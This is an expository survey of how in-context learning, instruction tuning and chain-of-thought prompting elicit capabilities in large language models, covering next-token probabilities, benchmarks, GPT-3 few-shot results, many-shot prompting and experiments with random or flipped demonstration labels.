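# In-context learning, instruction following and chain-of-thought prompting as ways of eliciting the capabilities of large language models

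## How a prompt works and what it means to elicit a capability

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user gives it a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model produces what comes next, which may be an answer, a translation or code. How well it does depends a good deal on how the prompt presents the task. A model that gets a question wrong when asked one way may get it right when asked another way. Three methods became standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. In-context learning puts examples or a description of the task into the prompt. Instruction tuning trains the model further to follow the instructions in a prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

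Companies and governments treat the resulting scores as evidence about a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, so it matters how reliably the three methods show what a model can do. A good score under a fair prompt is reasonably strong evidence of an ability, but a bad score is much harder to interpret.

### What the model computes

Take a small arithmetic problem:

> A library cart has 5 shelves with 14 books on each. Ines takes 23 books off the cart for repair. How many books are left on the cart?

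Two steps solve it: 5 × 14 = 70, then 70 − 23 = 47.

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program then picks one (either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop. Each pass adds one token, so generating a thousand-token essay takes a thousand passes.

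Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditioned on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far:

p(y | x) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "47" a probability of 0.3 as the first token after the library problem, and then gives "books" a probability of 0.5 after "47". The probability that the response starts with "47 books" is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

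Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of text. As Aboulalaâ notes, a high probability in the formula therefore means that a token is typical, not that it is correct.

The last stage of the computation shows why a prompt can change so much while the weights stay put. The network compresses the whole text so far into one vector h, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each token v in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the inner product of that vector with h is the token's score, z_v. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

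p(v | x) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A lead of 2 in score makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as another. Now add a word to the prompt. The weights are exactly what they were, but h comes out different, so the scores shift and the probabilities shift with them. The same thing happens every time the model writes a token, since that token becomes part of the text behind the next one. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes prompting in these terms: the parameters stay fixed, and behavior changes because the context does.

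This is also how one set of weights can perform many tasks. Radford and colleagues (2019), in the GPT-2 paper, wrote that a general system should model p(output | input, task), because the same input requires different outputs for different tasks, such as translation and summarization. In a prompted language model, x contains both the task and the input, and the model has to infer from the text which is which.

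### Three kinds of model, and an unhelpful continuation

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can carry out new ones. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with all three types: Base; Instruct, which gives shorter and more direct responses; and Think, which writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

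Give a base model the library problem with nothing after it, and it might well write this:

> A library cart has 6 shelves with 12 books on each. Omar puts 15 more books on the cart. How many books are on the cart now?

Another problem is a good continuation, because problems like this one tend to appear on worksheets, where one problem follows another. But it is useless as an answer, and it doesn't show whether the model can multiply 5 by 14.

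GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, did the same thing. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, the version trained to follow instructions, started telling the story of people going to the moon. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), attributes the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a webpage differs from following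 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Very little text is often enough to bring a base model back to the task. Adding "Answer:" after the library problem makes a number a far more likely next token, because numbers usually follow that word on worksheets. Similarly, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response (y₁ and y₂ in the formula above) and letting the model write the rest can bring its reasoning performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. The paper traces the effect to associations in the training data, and changing those associations can remove it.

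### What counts as having a capability

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools, sampling or light fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists access to a command line and choosing the best of several responses among the techniques. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got and the higher score it would have got with better elicitation.

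That definition depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English, where a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary. For the library problem, "Answer:" is plainly reasonable and "the answer is 47" plainly isn't. "Work out first how many books the cart held" falls somewhere between, since it gives the model the plan but leaves it the arithmetic.

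A prompt can also produce a right answer by accident. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct but doesn't show that it can add. They think most practitioners loosely assume that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions, and they object that this rule counts such coincidences as capabilities. They propose instead that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and the proposal does not depend on models being agents.

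*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over prompts instead of looking for one that works. It counts a capability as present if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. If a model scores 90% under one reasonable prompt out of ten and 5% under the other nine, Greenblatt and colleagues would say it has the capability. Its average of 13.5% would fail any demanding baseline, though the paper uses the word "latent" for capabilities that the right prompt or some steering can bring out. The best prompt is important when assessing the risk of misuse, because a determined user will look for it. The average is more relevant when deciding whether to release the model to ordinary customers.

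Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a capability was elicited or added, since training can do both. OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. That is a decent reason to expect mostly elicitation, but it is not a measurement, and a small amount of training can still teach a model something.

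Under any of the definitions, one reasonable prompt that works reliably is enough to show that a model has a capability, but it is difficult to show that a model lacks one. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a hard-to-find prompt that nobody has tried might still elicit it.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a scorer marks a model wrong on the library problem. One explanation is that the model lacks the ability. In that case, it adds 23 to 70 instead of subtracting, writes 93, and keeps making errors like this on similar problems however they are worded. A single 93 isn't enough to show this, because it could be due to chance in sampling. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore looks for a stable pattern of failures across groups of similar items before calling anything a weakness.

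Another is that the model did not infer what the prompter wanted, as in the example of Omar and his 15 books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes a subtler case in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A standard language model "has no way of knowing" that the passage ends after one more word, so it also gives probability to longer continuations that make sense. GPT-3 got 76.2% of the endings right when it simply continued the passage, and 86.4% when the test was presented as filling in a blank, with several solved examples in front. The weights were the same in both runs, so the lower figure understated what GPT-3 could do. But the new format also cut the smallest model's score by almost 20%, which shows that a prompt that clarifies the task for one model can confuse another.

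A scorer can also reject a correct answer because of its form. A program that looks for the string "47" will mark "forty-seven" wrong. Harding and Sharadin cite a published example from Chen and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because it had started to format its code in a way the scoring rule did not handle.

These causes are hard to tell apart from scores alone, because each produces a wrong answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply an idea from child psychology. A child may fail a test because the question is confusing or because there is too much to remember, and psychologists call such obstacles task demands. A language model's score likewise depends on both what the model knows and how well it can interpret and carry out the test. One way to lower the demands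 is to skip the written answer and check whether the model gives the correct answer, say "47", a higher probability than a wrong one, say "93". Across four kinds of task, from analogies to judging grammar, Hu and Frank got higher scores from the less demanding versions. At least for arithmetic, though, preferring 47 to 93 is easier than producing 47, so this kind of test can overstate the model's ability if the wrong options are easy to rule out.

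How to treat a model's misreading of a request also depends on what the test is for. The misreading is noise in a test of arithmetic, but it is the result of interest in a test of whether the model follows instructions.

### Benchmarks and units

A benchmark is a set of questions together with a rule for scoring the answers. Four of them come up again and again in research on the three methods:

- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
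- MATH has 12,500 much harder problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU has over 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 varied tasks, many of them puzzles in logic or language, on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater.

The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), for instance, scores GSM8K by exact match, so an answer must agree exactly with the reference. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, which offers four options per question, and close to nothing on GSM8K, so what counts as a low score depends on the benchmark. A point is one percentage point of accuracy. GPT-3's rise on LAMBADA from 76.2% to 86.4% is 10.2 points, which is 13% more right answers or 43% fewer wrong ones, so writers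 can make the same gain look larger or smaller by choosing which figure to report. Small differences may be due to chance. The GSM8K test set has about 1,000 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way.

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters or by its training computation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training computation is the amount of arithmetic used to set them, often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. Models with very different numbers of parameters can need similar amounts of training computation. Brown and colleagues note that a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters and the earlier RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million, both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days.

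In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K. From what they called a naive extrapolation of the trend with size, they estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. Models with a tiny fraction of that number have since passed 80%, using different training and prompts.

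## Showing examples in the prompt

In-context learning usually involves putting solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, in the prompt. GPT-3 made the idea famous in 2020, but OpenAI had tried an early form of it in 2019 on GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) noticed that ordinary web pages contain many small demonstrations of tasks. A news story that quotes someone in French, for example, often gives the English translation right after. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported surprising results without fine-tuning, "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way".

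To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let GPT-2 continue. Without this hint, the average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 21.4 to 15.0. Even with the hint, the summaries were poor, scoring only slightly higher than three random sentences from the article, which scored 21.0. To get a translation, the researchers wrote example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 into French and 11.5 into English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. These scores are low, but GPT-2's training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

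GPT-2 did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. It scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, even though they had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

Radford and colleagues called all of this "zero-shot" because GPT-2 had no training on the tasks. Brown and colleagues found the term ambiguous, since some of the prompts included examples, and in the GPT-3 paper they used it only for prompts without examples.

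### GPT-3 and the four settings

Brown and colleagues distinguish four ways of getting a model to do a task:

- Fine-tuning changes the weights, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples.
- Few-shot prompting puts as many demonstrations in the prompt as will fit, usually 10 to 100.
- One-shot prompting gives one demonstration and a description of the task in words.
- Zero-shot prompting gives only the description.

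"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with a few demonstrations, one demonstration or none, and left fine-tuning for later work. The context window, the longest text the model can take in at once, limited the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words.

Few-shot prompting needs far less data than fine-tuning, and the model is less likely to pick up quirks of one narrow dataset. One-shot prompting is closest to how people often explain a task to each other. Zero-shot prompting can be "unfairly hard", in the paper's words. For example, if someone asks for a table of world records for the 200-meter dash without saying what it should contain, even a person might not know what to include.

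None of the three prompted settings changes the weights, so every new prompt has to include the demonstrations again.

### A few-shot evaluation, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to give GPT-3 the library problem with k = 2 demonstrations. The tester draws two solved problems at random from the benchmark's training set, writes them in a fixed layout, and adds the test question in the same layout with the answer missing:

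> Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls on each. She sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? A: 29
>
> Q: A hall has 6 rows with 11 chairs in each. Workers take away 8 chairs. How many chairs are left? A: 58
>
> Q: A library cart has 5 shelves with 14 books on each. Ines takes 23 books off the cart for repair. How many books are left on the cart? A:

The repeated "A:" makes a number a likely continuation, much as "Answer:" does for a base model. For some tasks, Brown and colleagues also put a line of instructions at the top of the prompt. More demonstrations usually, but not always, helped, so where a benchmark had a separate development set, they tuned k, the number of demonstrations, by trying a few values on that set and using the best one for the few-shot test.

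If a task calls for free text, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the reference answer. GPT-3 generated these answers with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step (here four) instead of only one.

If the task is multiple choice, the model doesn't have to write anything. The program appends each option c to the prompt x and computes its probability. A long option tends to have a low probability simply because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so the usual score is an average over the option's n tokens:

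score(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

On three benchmarks, Brown and colleagues got better results by dividing out how probable the option is regardless of the question:

score(c) = p(c | x) / p(c | "Answer:")

Suppose the options for the library problem are 47 and 50. After the full prompt, the model gives 47 a probability of 0.20 and 50 a probability of 0.25, because round numbers are common everywhere. After only the word "Answer:", it gives 47 a probability of 0.01 and 50 a probability of 0.10. The ratios are 20 for 47 and 2.5 for 50, so this rule picks 47, whereas choosing the more probable option after the full prompt would give 50.

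### What demonstrations did for GPT-3

The table shows some of Brown and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages correct, except for CoQA and QuAC, which use F1.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
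| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| RACE (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| QuAC (dialogue about a text) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
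| ANLI, first round (does one sentence follow from another?) | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |

The largest gains came on the word puzzles, which used 100 demonstrations. In one puzzle, the model has to recover "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". GPT-3 could hardly do these puzzles from an instruction alone, and they are artificial enough that web text is unlikely to contain them. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the task from the prompt, though they couldn't confirm that the puzzles were absent from the training data.

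Performance on WebQuestions also improved a lot, but perhaps for a different reason. The paper suggests that the benchmark's questions or the style of their answers were unusual for GPT-3. Demonstrations can show the model what style of answer to give without teaching it any facts. So a large few-shot gain may mean that the model learned a new procedure, or only that it inferred what the benchmark required.

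With demonstrations, GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right but only 9 to 10% of five-digit problems. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, so memorized answers can't explain much of the score. Many of the errors were failures to carry a 1, which also suggests faulty calculation more than faulty memory. On problems that combine two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5), GPT-3 got 21.3% right. The library problem combines two operations on larger numbers and presents them in a story, so GPT-3 would probably have failed it in the format above.

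Demonstrations helped very little on the tasks at the bottom of the table. On ANLI, where guessing gets 33%, GPT-3 clearly beat guessing only in the third round. On RACE it was far behind the best fine-tuned system, which scored 90.0, and on QuAC it was 13 points of F1 below an early baseline. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences or snippets. Its result on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, fits this suspicion. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt several ways didn't help.

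### From dozens of demonstrations to thousands

By 2024, context windows had grown to 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 and two million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, enough for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Using this many is called many-shot prompting. According to Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that extra demonstrations generally helped Gemini 1.5 Pro.

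Adding more demonstrations can raise accuracy a lot. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models on five tasks that involve labelling short texts. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an extended context window by 36.8 points on average across the tasks, and by as much as 50.8. One of the tasks, Banking-77, sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as "lost or stolen card". A large gain makes sense there, because ten demonstrations can't show each category even once, let alone where one ends and the next begins.

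Larger models may stop benefiting from additional demonstrations sooner. Bertsch and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations of a task with 151 labels. Accuracy rose at first but leveled off quite early. Part of the rise came from the models outputting fewer labels that weren't among the 151, and listing the labels might have achieved this with a shorter prompt.

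With this many demonstrations, it also matters less which ones the prompt contains. On Banking-77, choosing the demonstrations most similar to the question beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared four selection methods with random choice on 18 datasets and three models, and the methods did better by a statistically significant margin in only 18 of 216 comparisons. Random choice also saves computation, because the same demonstrations can be used for every question, so the computer can process them once and store the result.

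### Where more demonstrations stop helping

Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 tasks, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more demonstrations, while summarization improved at a slowing rate. Translation and multiple-choice science questions gained little, and harder science and symbolic reasoning showed no consistent trend. Mathematics improved only when the demonstrations included worked solutions and the model was strong. A weakness of the design is that the researchers repeated demonstrations when a dataset was too small to fill the window, so some of the longest prompts contained no more information than shorter ones.

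They also tried to find out why the tasks differ. For each prompt length, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test question or the 10% least similar, and averaged this ratio over the lengths:

score without the least similar / score without the most similar

A ratio well above 1 means the model depends on examples that closely match the question. Classification tasks had high ratios, while mathematics and summarization had ratios close to 1. On tasks where models depend on close matches, the best models did well up to 64,000 tokens, but on the others many models got much worse at only 16,000.

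Other experiments had similar results. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini improved steadily with more examples on dialogue classification and on puzzles that need knowledge, such as working out dates, but not on puzzles that need several steps of deduction. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found average gains of 17% over zero-shot for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tasks that included medical and satellite images. That average uses the best-performing number of demonstrations for each dataset, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

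On school-style academic questions, by contrast, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with 250 to 400 demonstrations than with a few, and made more formatting errors. The paper recommends many-shot prompting for adapting a model to a specific task, not for general tasks it already knows well from training. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), two Gemini 2.0 models stopped improving at about 10 demonstrations on algebra problems and mostly got worse beyond 50.

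This is still largely true of newer models. According to *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 demonstrations raised accuracy by about 1.8% for o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, while a model with extra training in learning from many demonstrations gained over 15%. This suggests that the limit depends partly on training, and that developers could raise it.

A prompt's length may itself be a problem. *CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models learn new material from a long context, which need not consist of demonstrations. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10% with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. But longer contexts also contain more to learn, so length alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

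Reasoning models are an exception to the flat results on mathematics. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, filled prompts with worked solutions. Models without reasoning training gave unstable results and often got worse as the number of solutions grew, even at 70 billion parameters. Reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems when the number of solutions increased from 16 to 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per problem. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8% with 128 solutions. Choosing solutions to similar-looking questions made results worse in these tests, apparently because two problems can look alike and need different methods.

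### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting look like a serious alternative to fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Brown and colleagues report a score of 71.8 for GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 was much larger than the fine-tuned models, so these comparisons don't show which method gets more out of the same model.

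Bertsch and colleagues ran that comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the same data for both methods. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On most of the datasets, LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than would fit in the prompt. Full fine-tuning on far more examples gave the highest accuracy on most datasets. But when there were 151 labels to choose from, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting given the same number of examples. Each test used only 250 questions, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

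The amount of computation required often settles the choice between prompting and fine-tuning anyway. A thousand Banking-77 demonstrations come to about 27,000 tokens, and the model must attend to them for every question, even if some of the computation has been stored. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but much less per question afterwards. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 for a heavily used classifier. Prompting makes more sense when examples are scarce, the task keeps changing, or one model has to serve many tasks.

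### Demonstrations compared with instructions

Today's models can follow written instructions, which GPT-3 often couldn't, so instructions are now a stronger alternative to demonstrations. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on five tasks with three recent models of around 8 billion parameters. One prompt had three demonstrations with worked reasoning, picked at random from the model's own successful attempts. The other had an instruction to solve the problem step by step or, for a task that involved operating apps, the basic rules.

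Demonstrations gave the higher score in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Scores with demonstrations were higher for all three models on the app test, by one to two points, and lower for all three on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Perhaps the demonstrations on IFBench made the models more likely to repeat the form of earlier answers when each new question called for a different one. On competition mathematics, the same method raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 77.9% and cut Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%.

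Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods in which a language model writes and revises the guidance in the prompt based on its past attempts. Prompts with three randomly chosen demonstrations still scored highest in two of the 15 cases, mathematics with Gemma 4 and a retrieval task with Qwen3, although neither lead was statistically significant. A tester who wants to know what a small model can do should try both kinds of prompt, because which kind works better can differ between models.

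## What a model takes from the examples it is shown

GPT-3 performed better when shown demonstrations, but it could have been recognizing a task it already knew or learning a new relationship between questions and answers. Pan and colleagues (2023) called these task recognition and task learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for both inside language models.

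When a model is tested with demonstrations in its prompt, a good score reveals an ability the model already had if the demonstrations only identified the task. If they taught the task, the score partly reflects what the model learned from the prompt.

### Picking out a known task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the recognition account a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Ordinary documents have a consistent structure. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts text well has to infer early on what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues argue that the model does the same with demonstrations. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that the text pairs names with nationalities and continues "Marie Curie was" with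 "Polish".

For a finite list of tasks t, the account says:

p(y | prompt) = Σₜ p(y | t, question) · p(t | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the answer y if t is the task. The other factor is the probability of the task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the task's probability before any demonstrations, multiplied by the probability of each demonstrated answer under that task. (Xie and colleagues use an integral over a continuous range of "concepts" where this version has a sum.)

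Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give the example of the demonstrations "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit two tasks, naming the capital and naming the largest city. To put numbers on this example, suppose the capital task starts with a probability of 0.8 and the largest-city task with 0.2. Under either task, the right answer has probability 0.9, and where the two tasks disagree, the other task's answer has probability 0.1.

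Tokyo and Paris are right under both tasks, so these demonstrations leave the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. If the question is "USA →", the model gives:

p(Washington) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

p(New York) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

A third demonstration, "Australia → Sydney", multiplies the capital task's 0.8 by 0.1 and the largest-city task's 0.2 by 0.9. This gives 0.08 and 0.18, or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling to sum to 1. The probability of New York rises to 0.65 and that of Washington falls to 0.35. The answer changed because this demonstration separates the two tasks; a hundred more like Tokyo and Paris would have left the probabilities unchanged.

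An instruction such as "name the largest city" would shift the same probabilities. Tong and colleagues prove that, in their model, the influence of an instruction's wording generally shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

Real prompts also differ from the text a model trained on, since a biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible with enough demonstrations, as long as each one provides more information about the task than the unusual format removes. They also trained small models on artificial text and found that in-context learning depended on the documents having such hidden concepts. But the proof assumes that the task is among those behind the training text, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn other tasks.

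### What happens when the labels are wrong

Researchers have tried to separate recognition from learning by tampering with the labels in the demonstrations. These invented restaurant reviews show the main variants:

| Review in the demonstration | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup arrived cold. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| Our waiter was a delight. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
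| I would gladly go back. | positive | positive | negative | bar |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models demonstrations with random labels. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. They counted these as 12 models because they scored each one both by the probability of each label given the input (direct scoring) and by the probability of the input given each label (channel scoring).

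Random labels cost only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Most other changes did more damage:

- Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most of the setups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but at most 2 under channel scoring, where the model doesn't have to produce a label.
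- Listing only inputs or only labels, without pairing them, did about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up how inputs relate to labels. In their view, demonstrations mostly convey the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, and the model relies on its training for the rest.

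That conclusion is stronger than the random-label result supports. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. Suppose a correct label is nine times as probable under ordinary sentiment analysis as under a reversed version, and a wrong label is nine times as probable under the reversed version. Eight correct and eight wrong labels then cancel out, leaving ordinary sentiment analysis as probable as it was before the examples. A model that used every label would therefore do as well on this test as one that ignored them all.

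Labels that are all wrong make a better test, because sixteen of them would shift the odds toward the reversed task by a factor of 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion. Min and colleagues also ran this test on two of their smaller models. With every label wrong, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions but got nearly 10% worse at classification. So GPT-J relied mostly on what it had learned in training.

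Larger models are more likely to follow the labels in the demonstrations, even when those labels are wrong. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations but kept the correct answers for scoring, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 9.7%, so the model reversed most of them. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing.

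Size may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002 and trained it differently from GPT-3. Google's PaLM models give a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in size, and Wei and colleagues tested them with unrelated labels. Nothing in ordinary text links "foo" with bad reviews, so a model has to get that link from the demonstrations. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored around guessing, and the one with 540 billion scored well above it. Across tasks, replacing normal labels with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models much more than large ones. (Each dataset had only 100 test questions, so small differences mean little here.)

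A model could still succeed with foo and bar without learning a whole new task. It could recognize that the reviews differ in sentiment, a distinction it learned in training, and pick up from the examples only which word stands for which sentiment.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With the labels "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the plain version by 9.6 points. When all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell clearly below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. A likely reason is that instruction tuning gives the model thousands more examples of labels used with their normal meanings. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether the training strengthened the model's associations between labels and meanings or made it rely on them more. Instruction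 tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 followed them even though it had also been trained to follow instructions.

### Learning, but not the ordinary kind

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, suspected that accuracy was hiding some of the effect of random labels, because it measures only whether the model's most probable label is right. They also measured the probability the model gave to the right label, for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Wherever a model did better than chance with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered this probability. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the most capable model they tested, random labels lowered it on all nine tasks.

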